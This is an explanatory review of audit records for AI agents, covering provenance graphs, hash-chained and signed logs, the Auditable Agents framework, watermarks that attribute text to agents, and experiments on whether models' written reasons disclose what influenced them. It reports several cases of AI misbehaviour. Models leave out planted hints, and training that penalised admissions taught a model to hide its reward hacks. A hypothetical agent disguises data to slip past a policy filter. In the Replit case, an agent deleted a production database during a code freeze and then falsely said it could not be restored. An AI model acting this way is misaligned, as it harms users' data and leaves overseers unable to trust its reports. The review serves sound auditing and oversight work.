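The right prompt may also be hard to find. According to Flowcept's current documentation, a shared agent identifier links a tool execution to a model invocation. If one agent makes every choice in a print of 1,000 layers, 1,000 tool executions and at least 1,000 invocations share that identifier. The engineer needs a more specific link, or a careful comparison of timestamps, to match choice 2 with its prompt. The documentation mentions parent and dependency links in general but does not specify whether they cover this case.

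### Following it forwards

Choice 2 was an input to choice 3, which was an input to choice 4, and so on. In a print of 1,000 layers, a search forward from choice 2 therefore returns all 998 later choices. The search shows the engineer which choices the error could have affected, but not which ones it did.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes between a step using data and depending on it. Software can log that a step used some data, but whether the step depended on that data is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Testing that claim usually means running the step again with something changed. For the printer, the engineer could put the correct choice 2 into the prompt for layer 3 and see whether the language model still makes the same choice. This would take several runs, because a language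 model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Even that test would miss the physical effect. Setting C changes the metal in layer 3, which changes the next sensor readings and every calculation based on them. Souza and colleagues describe records for the sensors, the simulation and the agent, but none for printing. PROV could represent this step, because an entity can be a physical object. An activity called "print layer 3" would use choice 2 and generate the layer, and the sensor record would link to that layer.

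### One parent or several

TIBET allows each record one parent at most. The other causes go into ERAAN, its list of references. For choice 2, the relevant fields might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```
"parent_id": "choice-1",
"eraan": ["tbt:scores-2", "tbt:options-2", "tbt:response-2"]
```

The programmer has to decide which cause becomes the parent. If it is choice 1, the chain runs from choice to choice and never reaches a sensor reading. If it is the scores, the chain reaches the sensor data for layer 2 but leaves out choice 1.

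A program could also follow the reference list, and the signature covers the list, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. But TIBET protects the listed records less well than the parent. Its check for gaps covers only parents, so the chain still passes if someone deletes the record of the scores. The standard reference to another record contains an identifier but no hash, so a re-signed edit to the scores would also pass. The list also does not distinguish records that informed the choice from records that are merely connected to it.

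A format can avoid these problems by giving every cause the same treatment:

```
"causes": [
  {"id": "scores-2",   "relation": "used",        "hash": "..."},
  {"id": "options-2",  "relation": "used",        "hash": "..."},
  {"id": "choice-1",   "relation": "used",        "hash": "..."},
  {"id": "response-2", "relation": "informed-by", "hash": "..."}
]
```

An edit to any of the four records would then be detectable, as would the deletion of any of the first three. Deleting the last record would still leave no trace, as in any chain.

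Two designs record the order of events separately from their causes. In *AuditWeave* (2026), events form a single hash chain, and each event also links to all the events it depends on. *Soei* (2026), a design for monitoring teams of AI programmers, builds a PROV-style graph from a hash-chained log. For each link that software has inferred, the graph stores a confidence level and the events that support the link. Soei's prototype checked about 126,000 events a second. The printer produces about eleven records per layer, excluding data about the computers, so checking a 1,000-layer print at that speed would take less than a tenth of a second.

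### Protection against alteration

Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signatures or attestation in the description of PROV-AGENT. PROV defines how to describe events but not how to store the records. Flowcept can keep its records in ordinary databases such as MongoDB or Neo4j. Without further protection, an administrator could replace the prompt for layer 2, and the engineer's search would return the replacement with no warning.

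This is tolerable while the laboratory uses the records to debug its own system. But if the laboratory sold a part that later broke, the customer would have good reason to ask who could have edited the records.

The records also originate inside the agent's own program, as *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) points out. K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that runs on the user's computer, records every tool call in an append-only log that the agent does not write, and identifies files by their hashes. But the log stays in the user's project folder, so a sceptical outsider would still want a copy held elsewhere.

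### How well has anyone tested it?

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they used a workflow that "mimics" the real one across several computing sites. They explain how five example queries would move through the graph, but do not report how often a query found the true cause of an error, how long it took or how much the recording slowed the system. The evaluation shows that the format can represent the printer's decisions, but not that it helps engineers find errors faster.

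In a follow-up, *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments* (2025), researchers at Oak Ridge tested a printing workflow from end to end, but with a simulated manufacturing facility. Flowcept's *Publications* page listed no papers from 2026 when last archived in July, and no larger test of PROV-AGENT seems to have appeared since.

The team did test a chat assistant that turns plain-English questions into database queries. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) ran it on a chemistry calculation on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. They report that it answered over 80% of questions correctly or partly correctly, though by their own marking it managed eight of the ten they print. When asked how many atoms were in the original molecule, ethanol, it answered 81 instead of nine because it had also counted the atoms in every fragment.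 An engineer can catch such mistakes because the interface displays the query. The test covered searches of recent records held in memory. The team left tracing causes through many steps, which the printer case requires, for future work.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that large graphs are slow to search when software must decide immediately whether to allow an action, and suggests keeping full detail only for risky actions. An engineer investigating a finished print has more time. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026), recording every agent decision, model exchange and computing job added less than 1% to the running time of a system that analysed images of 360 plants.

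*AgentTrace* (2026) describes a case where a graph helped diagnose a failure. One AI agent wrote a faulty line of code, another approved it, and the program failed its tests. A language model asked to find the cause blamed the failed test, while a search back through the graph found the faulty line. The equivalent mistake on the printer would be to blame the layer where a flaw became visible.

*AgentEval* (2026) reports that, in practice, the median time to find the cause of a failure fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The first figure comes from a survey of 47 people and the second from system logs, so the true reduction could be quite different. AgentEval also automated the analysis, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of the graph from that of the automation.

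## The Auditable Agents study: what records let an auditor decide

PROV-AGENT's graph helps an engineer find the step where an error began. An auditor usually also has to decide whether anyone broke a rule, and even a detailed record may not settle that. *Auditable Agents*, a paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues at the University of Southern California, sets out what a record needs before an auditor can reach a verdict. It was published in April 2026 and later revised.

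The study's main example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the message revealed something that should have stayed private. The auditor has to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who was responsible.

### Five conditions and ten measures

Nian and colleagues write the auditor's verdict as a list of five items:

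$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the finding ("comply" or "violate"), $r$ is whoever or whatever was responsible, and $\sigma$ is the protection against alteration of the record. Each item depends on one condition, and each condition has two measures:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
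| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
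| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the evidence? | Level on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the record |

Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and delegations.

In one version of the email case, a policy check blocks the agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the new version. Suppose the log keeps only the database query and the final email:

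| Step | Event | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads customer records | Yes |
| 2 | The agent tries to send an email | No |
| 3 | A policy check blocks it | No |
| 4 | The agent rewrites the email | No |
| 5 | A person approves the new version | No |
| 6 | The agent sends it | Yes |

Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 are relevant actions, and the log contains two of these four. If each step is a separate phase, the log covers two phases out of six. Suppose also that an auditor needs four fields for each action (tool, input, output and time), and that the log has all four for the email but only the tool and time for the query. Then:

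$$\text{action coverage} = \tfrac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

$$\text{record fidelity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{4} + \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = 75\%$$

$$\text{phase coverage} = \tfrac{2}{6} \approx 33\%$$

An auditor who reads this log sees only a query followed by an email. Nian and colleagues point out that the auditor cannot tell whether the agent did its job or found a way around the policy. With the full record, the auditor could compare the two drafts. If the agent removed a customer's address after the block, the check worked. If it kept the address but disguised it from the filter, it evaded the check, and the person who approved the email may not have known about the block.

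Calculating these percentages requires knowing about all six steps. An auditor who has only the log does not know how many actions or phases are missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Zhao's proof about unlogged emails shows that the same problem affects actions. The measures therefore work best in tests, where the tester knows what the agent did.

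Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that suit the deployment, but they give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. A high average also may not help in a particular dispute. If a booking agent logs 396 of its 400 orders, its action coverage is 99%, but a traveller whose order is one of the four it missed has no record to rely on.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

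The framework covers "structural" rules, which a program can check, such as "no email without prior approval". A check can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The main formal result is that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every record that could help decide it.

Suppose a log lists 10,000 emails with their times, recipients and full text, but has no approval field and no separate approval records. In one possible history, a person approved every email. In another, nobody approved email 7,312. Both histories produce the same log, so no program can give the right answer for both. Logging another 10,000 emails in the same way would not help, but adding one field would. Compare these three entries:

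```
{"time":"10:05","tool":"send_email","to":"client@example.com"}
{"time":"10:05","tool":"send_email","to":"client@example.com","approval":null}
{"time":"10:05","tool":"send_email","to":"client@example.com","approval":"ap-31"}
```

The top entry doesn't show whether there was a violation. The middle one shows a violation if `null` means that the software checked for an approval and found none. The bottom one lets the auditor look up approval ap-31, which should have a time before 10:05 and a hash of the email. Without the hash, the approval might be for a different draft.

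Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition, which makes a rule decidable only if the record contains every required field. That definition is too strict for rules with alternatives. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, give the example of a hospital that may send a patient's health information only if either the patient has already consented or the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. An auditor who can confirm that the recipient was the patient's doctor and needed the information for treatment can conclude that the hospital complied, even if the log has no field for consent.

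Garg and colleagues treat each fact as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the rule as it can and returns the conditions that remain. These conditions are more useful to an auditor than a result of "undecidable" because they show which fact to look for next.

They also estimate how much of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a program could check. Of 84 clauses about sending information, it could settle every condition in 17 and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some conditions need human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious.

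The complaint in the email case probably needs such judgement too. A program can check whether someone approved the email, but whether the text disclosed too much depends on its meaning. Nian and colleagues leave rules of this kind as an open problem.

### The integrity scale

Nian and colleagues rank protection against alteration on four levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection |
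| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the signatures without relying on the original system |

A higher level does not protect against every fault that a lower one prevents. A level 1 log is supposed to prevent deletion, but a level 2 chain still passes verification after its newest entries are deleted. A signature does not solve this either, which is one reason to register records in an independent transparency log.

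*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) demonstrated the problem on a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The system writes each decision to a hash-chained database before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with a fault such as a crash, a frozen process or a lost network connection. Clients sent 155,946 requests, and every decision they received was in the chain. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. In five more runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still verified. Both setups protected entries against alteration in the same way, so they would rank equally on the scale, although only the first kept a complete record.

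Shaw also found records of decisions that may never have led to an action. In the fault tests, 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second limit, and another 287 requests got no answer although the system had recorded a decision. An "allow" in the log therefore does not prove that the tool ran, and an auditor also needs a record of the outcome.

Nian and colleagues give level 3 to Aegis, a program members of their team wrote to check an agent's tool calls before they run. The code printed in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) computes each hash from the trace identifier, the agent's identifier, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not from the decision to allow or block the call. Someone with access to the database could apparently change "block" to "allow" without invalidating the hash or the signature. The printed code may be a simplification, but an auditor should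 check which fields a signature covers before relying on the assigned level.

### What recording costs

Aegis is also the main evidence that auditing need not slow agents down. It scans the text in each tool call for signs of danger, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Yuan and colleagues measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls. They compare it with a language model's typical response time of 1 to 30 seconds:

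| | Added delay | Share of a 1-second response | Share of a 30-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.3 ms | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 95th percentile | 14.7 ms | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 99th percentile | 23.1 ms | 2.3% | 0.08% |

Few users would notice such delays. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values (8.1, 16.1 and 20.8 ms). The test ran on a local installation, so a distant server would take longer. When Aegis holds a call for approval, the agent can wait up to five minutes for a person to decide.

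These figures may not include all the time spent on recording, because Yuan and colleagues list text extraction, the web request, classification and rule-checking among the timed parts, but not signing or saving the record. Hashing itself seems to take little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log. At that size, a run with 1,000 events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte.

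Saving each record safely before answering takes longer. In Shaw's system, this took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the load was low. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of response times within half a second. The speed was limited because each new entry had to wait for the previous one. The tests ran on one laptop, so a larger server might do better. An office agent that sends a few emails an hour would never reach the limit. A travel agency with hundreds of bookings a second might need several chains, and four chains together handled about three times as many decisions as one.

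### Why 617 security findings are indirect evidence

Nian and colleagues also argue that public agent software is not ready for audits. They cite 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of the findings critical, and 64% of all 617 involved tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) looks for insecure code and settings, such as exposed passwords and excessive permissions. It does not test whether a project's logs include approvals or failed attempts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings do not measure auditability directly, but argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

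That is plausible, but a tool can have poor security and good records, or the reverse. It might run a dangerous command and log it perfectly. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent failed to record replies it rejected, which is not the kind of flaw this scanner looks for. Their audit of sixteen frameworks is better evidence about records because they examined the records themselves.

The number of genuine flaws is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. But in a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026) warns that flaws found by reading code may be impossible to trigger in a real run, and reports that the scanner found no validated vulnerabilities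 in another project, Langflow.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

People often copy an agent's answer into an email or a report, and the names of the agents that wrote it get lost. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding a statistical mark in the text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote each passage. It works like this:

1. Each agent has its own key.
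2. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. The agent's software shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text.
3. An auditor with a register of the keys scores every token against every agent's pattern.
4. The auditor averages the scores over windows of 64 tokens, because a single token reveals very little.
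5. Where the scores show that one agent has taken over from another, the auditor marks a boundary and assigns each passage to the agent with the best score.

The marks do not seem to make the answers much worse. Nian, Cao and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school maths problems, though samples of this size could miss a small effect.

They then tested the method in two ways. In one test, teams of four to six agents produced texts, and the auditor had to say which agent wrote each token. In the other, a language model read the transcript of a failed task and had to name the agent at fault:

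| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Say which agent wrote a token | 82–87% |
| Name the agent at fault, with names intact | 33–54% |
| Name the agent at fault, with names removed but marks available | 21–24% |
| Name the agent at fault, with neither names nor marks | 0–4% |

The gap between 82–87% and 21–24% is mainly due to the difference in tasks. Even with every name intact, the language model identified the agent at fault in only about a third to a half of cases, because knowing who wrote each passage doesn't show whose mistake caused the failure. Without the names, errors in recovering them lowered the score further.

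The result of 0–4% without marks makes the benefit of marks look larger than it is, because Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the names by labelling every agent "Agent". A language model that found the faulty passage still had no way to determine the right name.

On the authorship task, language models guessing from the text alone scored at most 32%. The best rival methods, which also used hidden marks, scored 79–84%, and the original paper reports 82–87% for the new method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having marks at all. *Auditable Agents* gives about 95% for the new method, possibly from an earlier version of the experiment, but the original paper's figure is safer to use.

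The marks survive some editing, but heavier rewriting gradually destroys them. Translating the text into another language and back lowered accuracy by about 2% for French and about 5% for Chinese. In these tests the auditor already knew where each passage began and ended, which made the task easier.

The method also depends on agents being honest and agreeing to use it. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery of marks. Forgery is a particular concern because anyone who can verify a mark can also fake one, as with the keyed hashes in Humotica's software.

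In the email case, an auditor could tell from the marks which agent wrote the sentence that disclosed the customer's information, but not who gave that agent the information, which tools it used, or whether a person approved the email. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery cannot check policies or repair altered records, and they do not offer it as a substitute for good logs.

### Are the five conditions necessary and sufficient?

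Nian and colleagues argue that each item in the verdict needs exactly one condition, so an audit needs all five and no others. They admit they have no formal proof that the list is complete. The number of conditions depends on how they divide up the verdict. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions another formal scheme that uses three properties: integrity, coverage and verifiability.

All five conditions are necessary for a full verdict, but some audits need only some of them. One trustworthy record of an unapproved email proves a violation, even if the rest of the run is missing. To prove that every email had approval, the auditor needs a record of every email. If nobody broke the rule, the auditor does not need to assign blame.

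It is more doubtful that the five conditions are sufficient. None of them specifies who keeps the records. An operator who writes and signs its own log can reach level 3 and still leave out an email. The action coverage measure would reveal the omission only to someone who already knew about the email. Nian and colleagues define auditability as producing, preserving and exposing evidence, but none of their ten measures covers how long an operator must keep the records or whether an auditor can obtain them.

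"Auditable Agents" argues that other candidates for a sixth condition fit within the five. For example, it treats timeliness, the delay before a violation becomes apparent, as part of policy checkability. But that delay is not one of the seven measures with a threshold, so a system that takes a year to reveal a violation could still count as auditable.

All the practical evidence also comes from the team's own tools, and no experiment has yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

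"Auditable Agents" treats privacy as a constraint on how to collect and keep evidence. This makes sense, because an auditor could reach a verdict from a log that exposed everyone's private messages. But privacy measures can remove fields needed to check a rule. For example, if an operator deletes all recipients' addresses, nobody can check the rule "no email outside the company".

The operator could keep only the part of each address after the @ sign, which is enough to check that rule without identifying the recipient. Nian and colleagues suggest similar approaches, such as selective recording, redaction and hashed summaries, but have not tested which preserve enough detail for an audit. The operator also has to choose the fields before knowing what a dispute will be about. If a customer later asks whether the agent wrote to a particular person, the operator cannot tell from the shortened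 addresses.

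## Can a recorded reason be trusted? Experiments on AI explanations

A log can show whether an agent broke a rule without showing why it acted. Auditors want to know why because the same action could be a mistake, a sensible exception or a sign that someone manipulated the agent. TIBET requires a reason in every record, and some other formats allow one. How much an auditor learns from a recorded reason depends on what produced it.

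### For and against a compulsory reason

Van de Meent and AI want a recorded reason so that auditors don't have to reverse-engineer the decision and the signer is held to an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low, and signs that reason. A year later, the applicant proves that the bank had the wrong income figure. Because it signed the reason, the bank can't simply say now that it refused because of a missed payment. It has to defend its original explanation or account for the change.

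This works even if the original reason was false, because other evidence can contradict a false statement on file. An investigator can also use the reason to decide which data to check first. Where people have a legal right to an explanation, the bank can use the recorded reason as a starting point.

A rule can require a language model to record a reason but can't ensure that the reason is true, and the model can always produce a fluent sentence. Ten thousand records with plausible reasons may reassure an auditor more than ten thousand blank ones, even if the reasons add no information.

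### Reasons that an auditor can recompute

TIBET's example of a reason, "Score 0.92 exceeds threshold 0.75", is the easier kind to check:

1. Find the lending policy in force that day and confirm that the threshold was 0.75.
2. Run the same version of the scoring model on the applicant's data and see whether it returns 0.92.
3. Compare the two numbers.

For step 2, the auditor needs the model and the applicant's data as well as the record, because the record doesn't show how the model arrived at 0.92.

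If the numbers match, the auditor knows that the policy supports the decision, but not that the bank followed the policy. An employee might have approved a friend who happened to score 0.92. To detect that, the auditor has to compare many decisions. If the bank refused people with 0.80 and approved others with 0.70, it wasn't applying its threshold.

Now suppose a language model makes the decision and writes, "Approved because of stable income and a long credit history." The auditor can check both facts, but can't recompute the decision because no written rule connects them to the approval. The model might have approved the application because a note in the file said the branch manager hoped for approval. Asking the model again only produces another explanation with the same problem.

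### Planting a hint

Researchers get around this problem by planting the influence themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question. It answers C.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to B, such as a remark that an expert favours B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

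The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The Anthropic team gave six types of hint to two models trained to reason in writing before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

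Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs.

| Model or type of hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's test) | 25% |
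| DeepSeek-R1 (Anthropic's test) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of Young's 12 models | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |
| Hints appealing to consistency, all 12 models | 35.5% |
| Hints that someone favours an answer, all 12 models | 53.9% |

A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned the hints better than its size did. Young had expected models to omit hints in metadata and hints about the grading most often, but they omitted the two types at the bottom of the table even more often. An auditor probably can't predict which influences a model will leave out, either.

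These rates are less precise than they look. In other work on the same 10,276 answers, Young compared three ways of deciding whether a model had disclosed a hint, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Comparing Anthropic's figures directly with Young's is therefore unsafe, but the choice of method doesn't explain a 50-point gap between two models in the same test.

Suppose an improper note influenced 100 of 1,000 loan decisions, and the model never reports an influence that didn't occur. Before reading the model's reasons, an auditor would put the chance that the note influenced any given decision at 10%. If the model discloses 40% of such influences, 960 decisions have reasons that don't mention the note, but the note influenced 60 of them, or about 6%. If the model discloses 90%, the note influenced 10 of 910 such decisions, or about 1%. With the 40% model, a reason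 that doesn't mention the note is therefore only slight evidence that the note had no influence.

Disclosure may also depend on whether the influence looks bad. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent that got the right answer from a document it shouldn't have seen might leave the document out of its stated reason.

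### Which text goes into the record

Reasoning models write a long working-out, often called thinking, and then the answer that the user sees. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. That conclusion is stronger than a keyword count can support, because answers are usually shorter and have room for less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which discusses the same 59-point gap, points out that such suppression would make the thinking less useful for monitoring.

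A programmer who has to fill a reason field will probably use the model's answer, or a one-line summary of it, which is less likely than the model's thinking to mention the hint. If the company encrypts the thinking, an outside auditor may have nothing better to examine.

### Do the written steps affect the answer?

A model can mention every influence on its decision and still write reasoning steps that play no part in it. To test for this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a model's correct multi-step answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. When the final answer was wrong, the error had usually spread from the altered step. When it was still right, the model had either openly corrected the error or continued as if it weren't there.

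With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, errors spread more often on harder material:

| Test | Correct answers before the damage | Damaged runs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model silently ignored the error in 94.5% of runs. A second small model, from Meta, showed the same trend. A third, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, resisted errors better throughout, so its trend was weaker.

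Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. Their results suggest that the type matters more than this in some cases. On one set of multi-step arithmetic problems, changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of runs, compared with at most about a quarter for misleading sentences.

Jia and Mu see two problems with monitoring an agent live. On easy tasks the written steps carry no signal, and on hard tasks the error spreads before anyone can step in. An auditor who reads the record a week later is better placed, because the written steps on a hard task have a fair chance of containing the mistake that caused the bad result, and the auditor isn't trying to prevent it.

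Other tests suggest that the model matters as much as the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. Removing a step changed a Claude Opus model's answer at most 15% of the time on any task, although the model got 86–96% of the answers right. DeepSeek-R1 needed over 90% of its steps on school maths, the same material on which Gemma ignored nearly every planted error. A step the model doesn't need can still be true, but it isn't good evidence of how the model decided.

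*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) connects these tests with the planted hints. When a prompt to one of the Qwen3 models contained a hint, most of the written steps made no difference to the outcome, apparently because the hint had already determined it. The thinking text had a similar effect on the answer that followed. With thinking switched on, 61% of answers were likely to be right from their first step, compared with 24% with it off. So the explanation in an answer often comes after the model has effectively solved the problem.

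Most of these experiments used exam-style questions, and none used an agent that approves loans or books flights. The models were either small or are now about a year old or older. The percentages may be quite different for the agents companies run today, but we can't assume they are better without testing.

### When training penalises admissions

A model can also become less candid. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

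Over the run, wording associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects real hacks, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
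| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hidden hacks had roughly quadrupled, but a supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run after Google hid the thoughts, the suspicious wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Google takes it seriously enough not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

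### Scoring agents on their reasons

TIBET's trust scores depend partly on how well an agent's stated reasons match what happened afterwards. Two agents handling refunds might skip the same identity check. One writes, "Refunding €80 without the identity check, because the checking service is down." The other writes, "Resolving the customer's request." If the customer turns out to be a fraudster, the first agent has recorded its own mistake, but the second agent's stated reason would match almost any outcome.

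An operator who wants high scores will then prefer the second agent, or tell the first to write less. If someone also uses the scores to train agents, the pressure is close to what Google applied by accident. Google's penalty concerned shortcuts and TIBET's score concerns accuracy, but writing vaguely is a good way to avoid both the penalty and a low score. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a model may need little training to follow an instruction to write less.

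A safer score would use actions and outcomes that someone other than the agent recorded, such as the refund and the missing identity check. Both agents would then lose the same number of points for skipping the check. The first agent's explanation would still help an investigator, and writing it would not lower the agent's score.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent supplied a detailed one:

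| The agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Nobody could restore the database, because all versions were gone | Lemkin restored it |
| It had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing | None |

The false statement about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion, because Lemkin might have abandoned recoverable data if he had believed it. He reported in a post of 19 July, which appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), that the rollback had worked after all.

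The best evidence against the agent was therefore a stored copy of the data and the fact that restoring it worked. Replit's product guide also contradicted the agent. The technology news site The Stack quotes a promise in the guide that a rollback would undo database changes. This was weaker evidence because the guide described the effect on the "development environment", whereas Lemkin had lost production data. Masad added that Replit had backups and a one-click restore.

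Replit has since changed the guide, and it now keeps development and production databases separate. According to the 2026 documentation, a checkpoint rollback never affects production data, which have a separate recovery tool. Someone who checked the agent's 2025 statement against this version might conclude that the statement was correct when the agent made it. A record should therefore identify the version of any rule or manual that a reason relies on.

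No backup or manual could confirm the agent's claim that it panicked. Fortune, The Register and The Stack cite no activity log showing which queries came back empty and what the agent did next. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. A log could have confirmed the empty queries, but not the panic. "Panicked" may just be the kind of word people use when they apologise for a disaster.

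A compulsory reason field would have preserved all three statements with a valid signature. According to Lemkin, the agent had also covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports before it deleted anything.

### How to record a reason

A format can keep the benefits of a reason field if it shows where each reason came from. For a loan decision that involved both a policy and a language model, the record might contain:

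```
"reasons": [
  {"kind": "rule",
   "produced_by": "policy-engine-4.1",
   "rule": "lending-policy-2026q1, section 4.2",
   "inputs": {"score": 0.92, "threshold": 0.75},
   "evidence": ["applicant-data hash", "scoring-model-2.3.1"]},
  {"kind": "model-explanation",
   "produced_by": "loan-agent",
   "source_text": "answer",
   "written": "after-action",
   "text": "Stable income and a long credit history."}
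]
```

The first entry lets an auditor repeat the calculation if the bank keeps the data and the scoring model. The second is a language model's statement, taken from its answer and written after the decision. A reason typed by an employee would need a third label, because people also leave things out, but the auditor can interview them.

Software outside the agent, such as a gateway or policy engine, should fill in the labels, since it can record which rule it applied. If the agent chose its own labels, it could present a guess as the output of a rule. The recorded inputs should also include everything the model read, or at least a hash of it. In the loan example, the branch manager's note would then be on file even if the model never mentioned it, and an auditor could run the decision again without the note to see whether the result changed.

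An auditor can treat a model's explanation as testimony and follow up on any admission. If the model writes that it skipped a check, the logs should show whether it did. But the auditor should not close an investigation just because the explanation mentions nothing improper, since some models left out more than half of the hints that had changed their answers.

The field can still be compulsory if it accepts "no reason recorded" as an entry. TIBET's rule would allow that entry, but programmers would not learn this from the draft. For automated decisions under a written policy, the format should require the rule and its inputs. For everything else, "no reason recorded" is better than a reason that a model wrote because the software required one.

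## The EU AI Act: what the law requires to be logged

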